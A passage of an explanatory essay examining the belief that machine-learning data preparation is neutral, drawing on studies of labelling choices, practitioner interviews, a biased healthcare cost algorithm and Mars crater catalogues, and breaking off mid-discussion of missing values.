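# The belief that data preparation is neutral: "mechanical neutrality" and the hidden interpretive work in machine learning

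## What does it mean to say that preparing data is neutral?

In machine learning, a program derives the rules for a task from examples instead of having developers write them. A team that wants a program to tell cars from trucks gathers several thousand photographs of vehicles and attaches to each a label, the answer it wants, "car" or "truck". Attaching labels is called annotation, and the people who do it are annotators. Annotation is one part of data preparation, which covers everything people do to turn a piece of the world into a dataset: choosing what the program should predict, collecting the photographs, throwing out the blurred ones, defining the categories, labelling, and combining the labels when several annotators have looked at the same picture. Machine learning is often described as if all this were a routine stage that comes before the real decisions. Such descriptions rest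 on an assumption of mechanical neutrality, the belief that a process is impartial because it runs by rule or machine, without human judgement.

The model, the program that learns, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a probability for each category. During training, a formula turns the gap between that output and the label into a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled category. Suppose the photograph shows a pickup, and the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.3 and "car" 0.7. The penalty is about 1.20 if the label is "truck" and about 0.36 if it is "car". The training procedure then shifts the adjustable values slightly to lower the penalty, so the label determines which category the model becomes more likely to assign to such vehicles. The procedure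 has access only to the photograph and the label, not to the vehicle.

Developers then test the model on photographs that they kept out of training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reduces this practice to splitting the data in two, letting people do what they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part. A dataset that many teams share for this purpose is called a benchmark. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, defines ground truth as "the assumed correct labels used to train and evaluate models".

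A model's score depends on which labels are assumed to be correct. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs, ten of them showing pickups, and a model calls every pickup a truck and gets everything else right. The model scores 100% if the ground truth labels pickups as trucks, but 90% if it labels them as cars. This difference can matter a good deal because benchmarks have become the main way of judging models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) repeats Hardt's name for this, the "iron rule" of machine learning: a new method is justified largely by beating the best previous score. A ranking doesn't show whether a ten-point lead comes from a better method or from the definition of a truck.

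Real labelling schemes classify pickups differently. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, labels them as trucks. Swarm Analytics, which sells traffic-counting software, labels them as cars, together with SUVs and minivans. In Austroads' *NEG6440 Concept Classification Scheme*, a draft from the body that represents Australian and New Zealand road agencies, the illustrative labels give the "ute", the local word for a pickup, its own class. The driving dataset *Mixed Signals* (2025) separates passenger vehicles from larger vehicles "primarily used for transporting goods", so an annotator has to guess how the owner of a given pickup uses it. None of these choices is an error, because the photograph doesn't settle which class a pickup belongs in.

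### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "mechanical neutrality" comes from Tarleton Gillespie's *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014), which discusses the algorithms that select what the public sees, such as search results, Facebook's news feed and Twitter's list of trending terms. No independent measure exists of which results are "actually" most relevant to a query, so engineers decide what looks right and adjust the algorithm until it produces that. Providers still need users to regard the results as impartial. Gillespie compared them with journalists, who support their own claim to objectivity with training, professional norms and a commitment to set their views aside. Providers rely less on these and more on "a technologically-inflected promise of mechanical neutrality". They present any choices they have made as part of the machine's workings, far removed from human intervention.

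Gillespie was of two minds about how sincerely companies promise their users objectivity. In the chapter, he calls the appearance of untouched automation "a deliberate fiction", but a few pages later he denies that Google's talk of objectivity is mere spin, describing it as a deeply ingrained understanding that shapes the company's technical work. Both can be true of a large company, but a belief that engineers hold in good faith needs a different remedy from a story they tell to deflect criticism.

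Gillespie's chapter is about ranking, but it starts with data. An algorithm that has to run without supervision can only act on information that somebody has already put into a fixed form, and the sorting this requires has consequences of its own. In 2009, more than 57,000 gay-friendly books vanished from Amazon's sales lists. The algorithm behind the best-seller list worked as intended when it skipped books in the category "adult", but these books had been put in that category by accident.

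Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) brought Gillespie's phrase "mechanical neutrality" into the study of data work, the human labour of preparing data, in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, based on fieldwork at companies that label images for clients. They quote the phrase as a promise often linked to "data-driven systems" in general, and reply that such systems need human discretion when organisations put them to use and, even more often, when people build them. They write that data work in particular is still often believed to be neutral, and describe this belief using words from Muller and colleagues (2019): "comprising unambiguous data, and proceeding through regularized steps of analysis". Muller and colleagues had used those words to describe a common picture of data science, which their interviews with practitioners then complicated. Miceli and colleagues added the word "neutral".

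The belief in its present form combines ideas about search engines and data science, but it is not a straw man. Passi and Jackson (2018), who studied a corporate data science team in *Trust in Data Science*, had already observed that people often understand automation as an absence of bias, and they tied this to the older scientific ideal of mechanical objectivity. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes a similar picture in the management of annotators. Targets for speed and output encourage managers to imagine labelling as standardised, interchangeable tasks. Annotators may then try to behave like machines, even when the client wanted human discretion. But quotations passed from one paper to the next cannot establish how many people hold the belief or which version they hold.

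### Four claims in one word

The version matters because "neutral" is a loose word. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) lists three things that people have meant by calling technology value-neutral: that a tool can serve many purposes, that it is neutral until somebody uses it, and that it merely applies a value-free, mathematical view of nature. All three concern finished technology. Applied to the preparation of data, the word runs together four other claims:

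- (a) Nobody makes any choices. The labels are there in the material, and annotators write them down.
- (b) People make choices, but the choices do not affect the results.
- (c) The choices affect the results, but they are technical and involve no values.
- (d) The choices follow a fixed rule, so nobody's preferences enter.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and the later sections test them one by one. The vehicle photographs already show that one claim can be true while another is false.

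The first claim, that preparing data involves no choices, is the easiest to refute. *(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms* (2020) uses this sense of neutrality, defining non-neutrality as the presence of elements that require programmers' discretionary choices. By that definition, a single choice makes data preparation non-neutral. The labelling policy in Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* includes one such choice. Foreground objects must never have holes, so whatever is visible through a car's transparent windows is labelled as car, though the glass could have been given the label of the street behind it. This choice makes no difference to a team that uses the labels only to count cars, but it could matter a great deal for a system that has to notice a child standing behind a parked car. Showing that someone made a choice therefore shows little by itself, because whether the choice is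 harmless depends on what the results are for.

Suppose a camera records 700 ordinary cars, 100 pickups and 200 heavier trucks. Trucks make up 30% of the traffic if pickups count as trucks and 20% if they don't, so the choice affects the result. The choice may still involve no values, at least on the account in *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023), where a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. A photocopier that blocks copies of banknotes is not neutral, because protecting the currency is not part of copying. But if a road agency wants the count to predict wear on the road surface, it can group vehicles by weight. The aim then determines where pickups belong, and nobody's interests or politics need to play a role.

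This defence works only when the aim is specific enough, as it is in the example. An aim such as "count the trucks" does not settle whether pickups count as trucks.

If a city plans to use the same photographs to charge trucks for entering the centre, the label determines who pays. An official might define "truck" to include pickups in order to raise more revenue, or exclude them to spare builders and gardeners the charge. Either way, the claim that no values enter data preparation is false. Annotators can still apply the definition to every pickup without exception, so the labels follow a fixed rule even though the rule reflects the official's preference.

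Real cases are usually less clear than this, because the outcome may be one that nobody wanted. In *nuScenes* (2020), a dataset for self-driving cars, annotators labelled objects in 23 classes, which the organisers then mapped onto a shorter list for their detection and tracking challenges. They assigned wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices to "void", outside the scored classes. The stated reason for the mapping was that some classes had only a handful of examples. This is technically reasonable and implies no opinion about people in wheelchairs, but it means that a model could do well in the challenge without learning to detect a wheelchair. Phillips-Brown cites a distinction from political philosophy between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effects, and the mapping may well have had the first without the second. *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) criticises the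 attitude among data scientists that taking political stances is not their job. Data scientists who tell themselves this are describing their aims, while somebody who objects to the exclusion of wheelchairs is talking about effects, so the two can argue without disagreeing about any fact.

The claim about fixed rules comes closest to Gillespie's phrase, and it is partly right. A rule that applies to every photograph stops annotators from sorting pickups by mood or by their opinion of the people who drive them. But fixed rules do not guarantee neutrality, because somebody has to write them. For nuScenes, Scale, the company that supplied the annotation, says its contributions included deciding on the taxonomy and developing the instructions for labellers. Labelling may also be neutral without being mechanical. The *Mixed Signals* definitions depend on what a vehicle is primarily for, so annotators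 have to judge borderline pickups one at a time, but they may bring nothing to the task except an honest guess about the vehicle.

Rules also need judgement to work at all. Passi and Jackson (2017), in *Data Vision*, followed a university workshop whose students wanted to extract all the characters' speech from 131 English Gothic novels. They wrote a short script to cut the text at every quotation mark, but it made only one cut in the first novel they tried. The script worked as written, but the novel had no quotation marks, and the one it found was a scanning error. Some novelists marked speech with dashes, while others used dashes for unfinished sentences. The students settled on quotation marks alone, to keep things relatively simple. The script would then treat every book alike and miss any speech marked with dashes. Passi and Jackson call such work "rule-based" but not "rule-bound",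 meaning that rules structure it without fully determining it.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem, Phillips-Brown argues, because someone must still decide what to draw among. A newspaper with room for one interview might have two Democrats and four Republicans to choose from. A Democrat has a one in three chance of getting the interview if the newspaper draws among the six candidates, and a one in two chance if it draws a party first. A team that picks training photographs at random has the same decision to make. From the 1,000 vehicles above, with pickups as their own category, it can draw 300 from the whole set and expect about 30 pickups, or it can draw 100 from each category and get 100 pickups. Both samples are random, but the models trained on them may well differ.

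## Why is data treated as given, and do practitioners believe that it is?

People write the rules, draw up the categories and decide how to sample, yet data can still seem like something nobody makes, partly because of the word itself. "Data" is the plural of the Latin *datum*, "something given". The historian Daniel Rosenberg traced its use in English in a chapter of Lisa Gitelman's collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013). At the start of the eighteenth century, writers mostly used it for principles that both sides of an argument accepted, or for facts taken from Scripture. By the end of the century, they usually meant facts that someone had gathered by experiment or observation. Throughout, the word kept its role in reasoning as "that which is given prior to argument".

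School geometry still works this way. A pupil is told that the short sides of a right-angled triangle measure 3 and 4, and is expected to work out that the long side is 5 without asking who measured the other two. In the collection's introduction, Gitelman and Virginia Jackson contrast data with facts. A fact has to be true, but data can be bad or incomplete and still be data, because calling something data only means starting to reason from it.

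Training a model requires treating labels as given in this geometric sense, because the procedure has no access to the vehicle in the photograph. People make a mistake when they conclude that labels left unquestioned during training are beyond question. The phrase "ground truth" makes this mistake easier because it presents the labels as true, whereas a geometry teacher who gives lengths of 3 and 4 doesn't claim that they are the true lengths of anything.

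### Photographs, skulls and web pages

The belief also draws on an ideal that became dominant in the sciences in the mid-nineteenth century. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call it mechanical objectivity in *Objectivity* (2007), a study of the images in scientific atlases. Feinberg, in *The Myth of Objective Data*, illustrates their account with a fruit fly. An eighteenth-century illustrator drew an ideal fly with average features, although no actual fly is perfectly average, and drawing it well took knowledge and judgement. Scientists came to prefer a photograph of one actual fly because it did not depend on the illustrator's judgement. William Henry Fox Talbot, one of photography's inventors, called his book about his process *The Pencil of Nature*.

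Mechanical objectivity was never the only ideal. Admirers of photography also praised photographers for capturing "higher" truths, and even the plainest photograph depends on where someone chose to stand and point the camera. Daston and Galison treat mechanical objectivity as one scientific virtue among several, another being the trained judgement of a diagnostician who interprets a blurry scan. Scientists also soon found that cameras introduce distortions. According to Feinberg, specialists in scientific images long ago gave up the idea that machines produce faithful images, but in everyday talk people still call something objective when it seems to need no interpretation.

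The ideal lasted partly because it solved real problems. In the nineteenth century, craniologists measured the capacity of skulls by filling them with beans, buckshot or sand, and no two men got the same result. Ann Fabian, writing in Gitelman's collection, describes how the United States Army's medical museum was using water instead by 1884, with a thin rubber lining to stop leaks. One measurer recalled that, with water, nobody could use "muscular exertion" to press a few more beans into a head. This removed a way of cheating, whether deliberate or unconscious. But the craniologists were measuring skulls because they thought capacity might reveal differences between races, and a better way of filling skulls had no bearing on whether that idea was sensible.

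Theodore Porter gave a more political explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter argued that officials turn to numbers and strict rules when outsiders distrust them and they lack the standing to justify decisions by their own expertise. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed its cost-benefit calculations under pressure from rivals and critics who suspected it of favouring certain projects. People in that position need a rule they can point to, but they don't have to believe that it captures everything that matters. This possibility matters when engineers explain their own choices.

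By 2008 the ideal had taken a new form. In an essay called "The End of Theory", Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". His example was Google, which ranked web pages by the links pointing to them without any account of why one page was better than another. Anderson fairly described a method that worked very well, but he overlooked the engineers who had decided that a link should count as a vote. The appeal to quantity has survived. As Orr and Crawford (2024) note in *The social construction of datasets*, large datasets look more objective because they seem to leave less to choose. Rather than pick certain images of cats, a team collects as many as it can find online. The team still has to decide how many images are enough and how carefully to check that they show cats.

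The best-known reply to this way of thinking is older than Anderson's essay. In 2005 the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker wrote that "raw data" is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea". Gitelman and Jackson, who took the title of their collection from Bowker, list the verbs that usually go with data: collect, enter, compile, store, process, mine and, finally, interpret. Interpretation comes last, but the earlier steps need it too, because nobody can collect instances of something without first deciding what counts as an instance. Gitelman and Jackson don't conclude that objectivity is a myth. They also doubt that anyone would disagree with them. People accept that "raw data" contradicts itself and still use the phrase.

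That last remark makes the belief hard to study, because if nearly everyone would agree, when asked, that data involves interpretation, asking won't reveal much. Evidence of the belief would have to come from what people teach, what they reward and how they build datasets.

### Three clusters

Passi and Jackson, whose Gothic-novel workshop appeared earlier, also observed a graduate course in machine learning in the autumn of 2014. One of them enrolled as a student in the class of about 80 and took part for four months. The session they describe was about clustering, which means sorting things into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The instructor showed a picture of dots and asked the students how many clusters they saw. Most answered "three clusters".

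The instructor had expected this. He replied that the number was unclear, saying, "I haven't even told you what the similarity measure is." The students had assumed that dots were similar when the straight-line distance between them on the screen was short. He then showed them other ways to cluster the same dots, two that made two groups and two that made three.

So far this is a good lesson in how much interpretation goes into seeing a pattern. But the instructor went straight on to an algorithm, remarking that the class still hadn't defined similarity exactly but that it was intuitive. He drew eight dots without saying what they stood for, and no student asked. Each dot began as its own cluster. The rule was to find the cluster most similar to a given one and merge the two, where the distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members. The class applied the algorithm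 by eye, merging the eight dots into four pairs, the pairs into two groups of four, and those into one cluster of eight.

The choice of unit can change which dots the algorithm merges. Suppose the dots are bank customers, placed by age and income. Ana is 30 and earns $40,000, Ben is 60 and earns $40,100, and Cara is 31 and earns $41,000. If the bank records income in dollars, the distance from Ana to Ben is √(30² + 100²), or about 104, and the distance from Ana to Cara is √(1² + 1,000²), or about 1,000, so the algorithm puts Ana with Ben. If the bank records the same incomes in thousands of dollars, the distances are about 30 and 1.4, and the same algorithm puts Ana with Cara. The rule also doesn't specify when to stop merging, so anyone who wants several groups of customers rather than a single one has to choose between four and two.

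An exercise with unlabelled dots supports what Passi and Jackson call a rule-bound picture of data analysis, in which knowing the method is the same as knowing how to use it. They see the work as rule-based instead, and borrow a comparison with chess from the sociologist Andrew Abbott. A teacher can fully explain how a rook moves, but a beginner who has learned this still doesn't know where to move the rook in a particular game. Passi and Jackson don't want courses to drop the abstract exercises. Ignoring what the dots stand for lets one method work on customers, genes and novels, and they call this a great source of strength, but they object that it is only half of the training.

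The students in the Gothic-novel workshops, held at the same university the following spring, saw more of how data is made. After deciding to divide the novels at quotation marks, they ran their script on all of them. They reasoned that because quotation marks come in pairs, the script should cut each novel into an even number of sections. It returned an odd number for almost half of the novels, and the students took these for errors. Then one of them worked through a passage by Ann Radcliffe and realized that four cuts produce five pieces, so the odd counts were right and the even counts needed explaining. People who have been through this are unlikely to think of the data as given. The workshops were small, though, with nine to thirteen people in each, while the course had about 80 in one section alone.

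Feinberg, who teaches information science, describes students who already hold the belief when they arrive. Their first project is to design a scheme for describing some group of things, and they think it beneath them. They ask how else one would describe science fiction films, if not the way Netflix does. One especially conscientious student chose socks and allowed only features that could be measured, such as the thickness in millimetres, the exact materials and the circumference of the ankle opening. The student left out how the sock felt and what it would go with, as matters of opinion. Feinberg calls the decision to include the ankle measurement one of the most subjective choices imaginable, because the student made it purely out of a preference for things that look objective.

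"Subjective" is used here for both how a feature is measured and the choice of which feature to measure. Two people following the same rule with a tape measure would probably get similar figures for a sock's ankle opening, but the decision to measure ankles rather than softness is still a preference. The student nonetheless seems to have sincerely believed that leaving out human judgement was the responsible thing to do.

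### Work that nobody wants

Engineers also have career reasons to take data as given. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people who build AI for uses where errors can hurt someone, such as cancer diagnosis and landslide detection. They worked in, or on projects based in, India (23), the United States (16) and East and West African countries (14). The title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Interviewees said that new models led to publications, and publications to jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track and brought little reward. Many interviewees thought of data as "operations", closer to logistics than to research.

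The interviewees' education had prepared them to treat data as given. Courses used small public datasets that someone else had cleaned. "In real life, we never see clean data," said an interviewee who worked on healthcare in a West African country, and a US faculty member said that computer scientists never learn to think about collecting data. Yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

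Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further problems later, and 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one. A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but the patrollers who received its predictions said the locations were wrong. Most poaching attacks had never entered the data. Testing the model on held-back data can't reveal a gap like this, because attacks missing from the whole dataset are also missing from the held-back part. The model can still score very well, and a team that trusts the score has no reason to talk to the patrollers.

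Engineers can give data work low standing without believing that it is neutral, just as a hospital can pay its cleaners badly while knowing that infections kill. Sambasivan and colleagues say that the practitioners understood the importance of data quality, and that AI developers often spend enormous amounts of time on data. But many of the cascades came from plain faults, such as dust on a lens or a camera that the wind had moved, and someone who worries about such faults may still believe that data without them would need no interpretation.

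One interviewee, who worked on credit assessment in India, seems to have seen inaccuracy in data as both a fault and a matter of interpretation. He used insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims as ground truth. He first estimated that 10 to 15% of these decisions were inaccurate, which implies that each claim had a correct decision. Within a few sentences, he added that two people can differ about whether to accept a claim, and asked how anyone could tell whether the data was accurate.

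### What people say and what they build

Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, came closest to testing the belief directly. They interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 44 about annotator diversity, the idea that annotators with different backgrounds may label the same thing differently. The practitioners described annotator diversity with some subtlety but rarely acted on it when they planned a dataset. They attributed this to practical obstacles, including how little they could see of how annotators were hired.

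Dataset curators report similar obstacles in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024). One wanted annotators with varied backgrounds and beliefs, but asking about these might be illegal in some countries. Another needed medical experts to label radiology images and struggled to find any, even at $75 or $100 an hour. A third, who was labeling the styles of buildings in different parts of the world, explained that someone from the local culture who knows its architecture contributes something an outsider can't. None of these curators seems to believe that labels are simply there in the material.

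The most candid practitioners are the 18 dataset creators whom Orr and Crawford interviewed in 2022, whose datasets included some of the most widely used in the field. The creator of a large collection of Amazon reviews said that it was "not ground truth data" but a "big noisy mess". A member of the team behind LAION-5B, an enormous set of captioned images, called datasets "good enough". The maker of a dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture had wanted equal numbers of men and women, but under pressure of time and money the team kept everything it had already filmed, and men remained overrepresented.

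Some dataset creators also had a reason to be less candid in print. One told Orr and Crawford that conference reviewers look for a paper's limitations section and paste it into their reasons for rejecting the paper. If that is right, published descriptions of datasets will sound more confident than their authors are, which limits what a survey of papers can establish about belief. Munir and colleagues reviewed papers from seven publication venues between 2020 and 2025 and criticise the "positivistic fallacy" of a single ground truth. They can document how researchers handle disagreement and write about it, but a researcher who privately doubts the labels and one who has never thought about them may publish identical paragraphs. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, still think the machine learning community needs persuading.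 Because it is a position paper, it shows that three researchers consider the belief worth attacking but doesn't establish how many people hold it.

### Belief or convenience

The gap between what practitioners say and what they build has two possible explanations. They may sincerely believe that preparing data is neutral, at least when they are at work and nobody is asking them to reflect on it. Or they may know that it isn't and proceed as if it were, because a deadline is close and the alternative costs money. Teaching might correct a mistaken belief, but practitioners who already know that data preparation isn't neutral need a bigger budget, or reviewers who don't penalize them for saying so.

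Most of the interviews suggest that practitioners treat data as given out of convenience rather than belief. The IKEA team knew what it wanted but couldn't afford it, and curators looked for expert annotators but couldn't find them. Still, practical obstacles don't rule out the belief, since it causes some of them. An organisation that thinks anyone would give the same label has no reason to build a hiring process that shows who the annotators are. Years later, an engineer who does care about their backgrounds finds that the process doesn't show them, and truthfully describes this as a practical obstacle.

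The way practitioners talk about annotators also suggests that convenience is not their only reason for treating data as given. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of requesters (the clients and teams that order labels), reports that they more often describe crowdworkers as possible sources of bias than as people with relevant knowledge. Worry about an annotator's bias can be well founded, but if practitioners mention annotators only as sources of bias, they must be assuming that a correct label exists without annotators, who can only distort it.

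Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025) describe a more complicated case in *Everybody knows what a pothole is*. In 2021, two of them held online workshops with eight people who worked in or around machine learning. One participant, whom they call Amie, coordinated annotators at a labelling company that had received a task about potholes. The company assumed that anyone could do it because everybody knows what a pothole is. But the photographs turned out to come from Japan, where streets and potholes look different from those in Canada, and the annotators began arguing about which holes counted. Amie had learned from this that an ordinary object can be hard to label. Yet in the same workshop, she said that an insurance company would need its own underwriters to label risks, whereas a hundred gig workers could map where farm fields end. That task may also require judgement, such as deciding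 whether a strip of rough grass belongs to a field.

Amie's remarks suggest that asking whether practitioners hold "the belief" is too crude. She plainly didn't think that labelling in general was free of judgement. She thought so about particular tasks that looked easy to her, and had changed her mind about one of them after it went wrong. Bennett and colleagues interpret such assumptions as part of a long history of treating visual work as unskilled. Another possible, simpler explanation is that people notice interpretation when they find it difficult. Either way, the belief would be sincere but limited to some tasks, so a general question about neutrality would miss it.

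A team at Google assembled C4, a huge collection of web text, to train a language model. To remove pornography, the team used a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Going through the list and striking out a few words would have taken very little time, so the effort involved is a poor explanation for the team's decision not to do it. One member told Orr and Crawford that if they had changed the list, "then we were putting our own beliefs about what is and isn't bad". But using the list unchanged meant adopting someone else's beliefs. The filter removed a disproportionate amount of health information for LGBTQI+ people and of text in marginalised dialects of English, and the same team member later called it "very poor and boneheaded".

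The team member didn't think the list was correct, and everyone on the team must have known that someone had chosen the words. But they seem to have believed that they could stay neutral by following a fixed rule instead of choosing the words themselves. That belief seems to have been at least partly sincere. It was also convenient, and not only for the engineers. Google's lawyers discouraged the team from publishing a cleaned version of public web data because, as the team member explained to Orr and Crawford, the company avoids any statement that some web pages are better than others. The team published instructions for making the dataset instead. Like Porter's officials, an organisation that expects hostile questions prefers a rule it didn't write, whatever its staff believe about the rule.

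These studies are too small to give reliable percentages. If 15% of all dataset creators sincerely believed that their work involved no judgement, a random sample of 18 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. A random sample of eight would miss them about as often if 31% of all creators believed it. The samples also weren't random. Orr and Crawford began with the makers of the most cited datasets, then relied on personal contacts and introductions. They found few people at companies who would talk. Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and couldn't watch anyone at work because of the pandemic. People who agree to spend an hour discussing how they made a dataset have probably thought about it more than their colleagues have.

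The interviews are also getting old. Sambasivan and colleagues held theirs in 2020, Bennett and colleagues ran their workshops in 2021 and Orr and Crawford finished in September 2022, so a paper published in 2025 can rest on fairly old evidence. The studies aren't fully independent, either. Kapania co-wrote two of them, and Bennett and colleagues began their workshops by showing participants a diagram of the machine learning process based on earlier research. A better test, which none of these studies tried, would give teams enough money and time to hire whichever annotators they liked. Teams that had been held back by cost would spend the money on experts or on annotators with different backgrounds, while teams that believed labels were neutral would probably buy more labels of the same kind.

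The available evidence suggests that hardly any experienced practitioners think datasets involve no choices. Where their work doesn't reflect this, the reason is mostly convenience. Some do appear to hold narrower beliefs sincerely, such as feeling that a particular task is obvious or hoping that a borrowed rule keeps their own values out.

The two explanations can also follow one another. Feinberg imagines a team that uses people's phones to count their steps. Different phones count differently, so the team works out a correction that removes 80% of the variation, tests it on three popular models and promises to mention the limits in anything it publishes. After a while the researchers forget that the correction was only partial. People who take over a finished dataset may never learn of such compromises. The makers of TweetEval, a benchmark for classifying tweets, built it largely from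 already published datasets. One of them told Orr and Crawford that, for this reason, "we didn't even check for these kinds of biases".

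## Where does judgement enter when a dataset is made?

Reusing a finished dataset, as TweetEval does, means inheriting decisions from every stage of its preparation. Somebody chose what the program should predict, then what to observe, how to clean the observations and which categories to sort them into. Real projects rarely follow this order. In *Unsupervised by any other name*, Bechmann and Bowker (2019) trace the human choices in their own laboratory's work on Facebook data and describe steps that developers repeat whenever the results don't satisfy them.

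Högberg and colleagues write of "a ground truth" and "ground truths", because different decisions in making a dataset produce different ground truths for the same task. For a particular dataset, it helps to know what else its makers could have decided and whether that would have served them better.

### The target

Choosing a target means turning a stated purpose into a column of values that a model can learn to predict. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so the health systems want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most. No column in the records identifies these patients, because benefit is the difference between how a patient does in the programme and how the same patient would have done outside it. Health systems therefore assume that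 the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developers of one widely used commercial algorithm then substituted cost for need by training it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th. If the score reflected need equally well for everyone, Black and White patients with the same score would be equally sick on average. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

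The health system's spending explains the disparity. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They saw doctors in outpatient clinics less often and went to emergency departments more often. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap in spending to unequal access to care. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have ranked Black patients too low. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

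Other targets were available. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and then worked with the researchers on a replacement. A target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of chronic conditions removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure.

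The algorithm's stated goal was to identify complex health needs, and the combined target was plainly better than cost for that goal. A health system could defend cost as a target if it only wanted to find its most expensive patients. The combined target still required judgement, since a simple count of chronic conditions gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. A team could make these choices differently, but some choices are better than others.

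### What to observe

Once a team has a target, it must decide which parts of the world to record, with what instrument and when. These decisions can determine the label as well as the image. *New Craters on Mars* (Daubar, Dundas and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,203 craters that formed within the last few decades. To establish that a crater is new, or "fresh", researchers need one image of the site without it and a later image with it. The time between the two images ranges from one day to 33 years.

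Under this rule, two identical craters that formed on the same afternoon can get different labels. If a spacecraft had photographed only one of the sites beforehand, only the crater at that site counts as fresh.

*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Observational Biases When Detecting New Impacts* (Wagstaff, Daubar and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how many craters the rule leaves out. The team trained a model on craters from the catalogue, ran it on 112,207 images from Mars orbit, and had four people review the 1,000 highest-probability candidates. The reviewers accepted 169 as fresh. Another 465 looked fresh but had no earlier image to prove it. The other 366 were old craters, duplicates, or features such as shadows that the model had mistaken for impacts.

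Högberg and colleagues, including Wagstaff, say that the definition probably caused some fresh craters to be labelled "not fresh". The reviewers were more careful than this suggests, because they put the 465 craters in a separate category, "undateable fresh impact". But the catalogue leaves such craters out, so anyone who uses it as a complete list of recent impacts will still treat them as not fresh.

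The rule suits the catalogue's main purpose, which is to work out how often craters form. Scientists need to know when each crater formed to do this, and the marks around an impact fade over time, so appearance is a poor guide to age. Somebody looking for places where impacts have exposed buried ice might prefer the longer list. Högberg and colleagues argue that more data would not solve such problems, because no amount of it can remove the element of choice. The craters are an example of this. More images will help to date future impacts, but nobody can now photograph a site as it was before an existing crater formed.

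The craters in the catalogue were also concentrated on dusty ground, although Wagstaff and colleagues expected impacts to occur at the same rate everywhere. An impact on dusty ground blows away bright dust and leaves a dark mark many times wider than the crater, which is easy to spot from orbit. Impacts on rocky ground leave less visible marks. Scientists distinguish dust from rock by thermal inertia, a measure of how well the ground holds heat, which is low for dust and high for rock.

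Wagstaff and colleagues measured this skew by dividing the ground into ten bands of thermal inertia and comparing each band's share of the craters, O, with its share of the surface, E. They summed O × ln(O/E) over the ten bands, so the result is zero if craters are spread evenly. If half of Mars were dusty and 80% of the known craters were there, the result would be 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. The result was 0.337 for the craters that people had found and 0.528 for the model's most confident finds. By this measure the model made the human bias worse, although Wagstaff and colleagues describe it as replicating that bias.

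As with the poaching model, testing on held-back data did not reveal the skew, because the model classified 97.5% of those images correctly. The skew could mislead scientists who use crater counts to estimate how old a surface is. Suppose they count 100 craters on a surface where ten form every million years, which would make it 10 million years old. If they have missed half of the new craters, they will believe that only five form every million years and estimate its age at 20 million years.

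Wagstaff and colleagues reduced the skew to 0.316 by having people review the best 100 candidates from each band instead of the best 1,000 overall. They also found five additional likely craters this way. The skew was only slightly lower than the 0.337 from human searches, and the method required someone to suspect in advance that the type of ground mattered.

### Cleaning

Collected observations contain gaps, duplicates and strange values, but most models need a complete and consistent table. Whoever cleans the data has to decide which oddities are faults. Bechmann and Bowker describe Walford's 2014 study of sensors in the Brazilian rainforest, where staff routinely rejected any temperature reading outside a permitted range. If the upper limit were 45°C, this rule would remove a reading of 60°C from a broken sensor, but also a genuine reading of 46°C. A scientist who later searched the database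 for unprecedented heat would then find no record of it.

Cleaning can also mean reducing data to a size that computers can handle. Högberg and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. In the 1990s, its makers shrank the images from 128 × 128 pixels (16,384 in total) to 28 × 28 (784) because computers then couldn't process larger ones. Researchers have since trained thousands of models on images of this size. These models can't process the original images or modern scans until someone shrinks them to the same size.

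When a value is missing, the team has to choose what to put in the empty cell. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 people who received a loan. It recorded an income for 800 of them, of whom 80 (10%) failed to repay. The income is missing for the other 200, of whom 40 (20%) failed to repay. The true default rate is therefore 120 out of 1,000, or 12%.

The simplest option is to drop the 200 incomplete records. This lowers the default rate to 10% and removes a third of the defaults. It also leaves the bank with no estimate for the next applicant who doesn't state an income.

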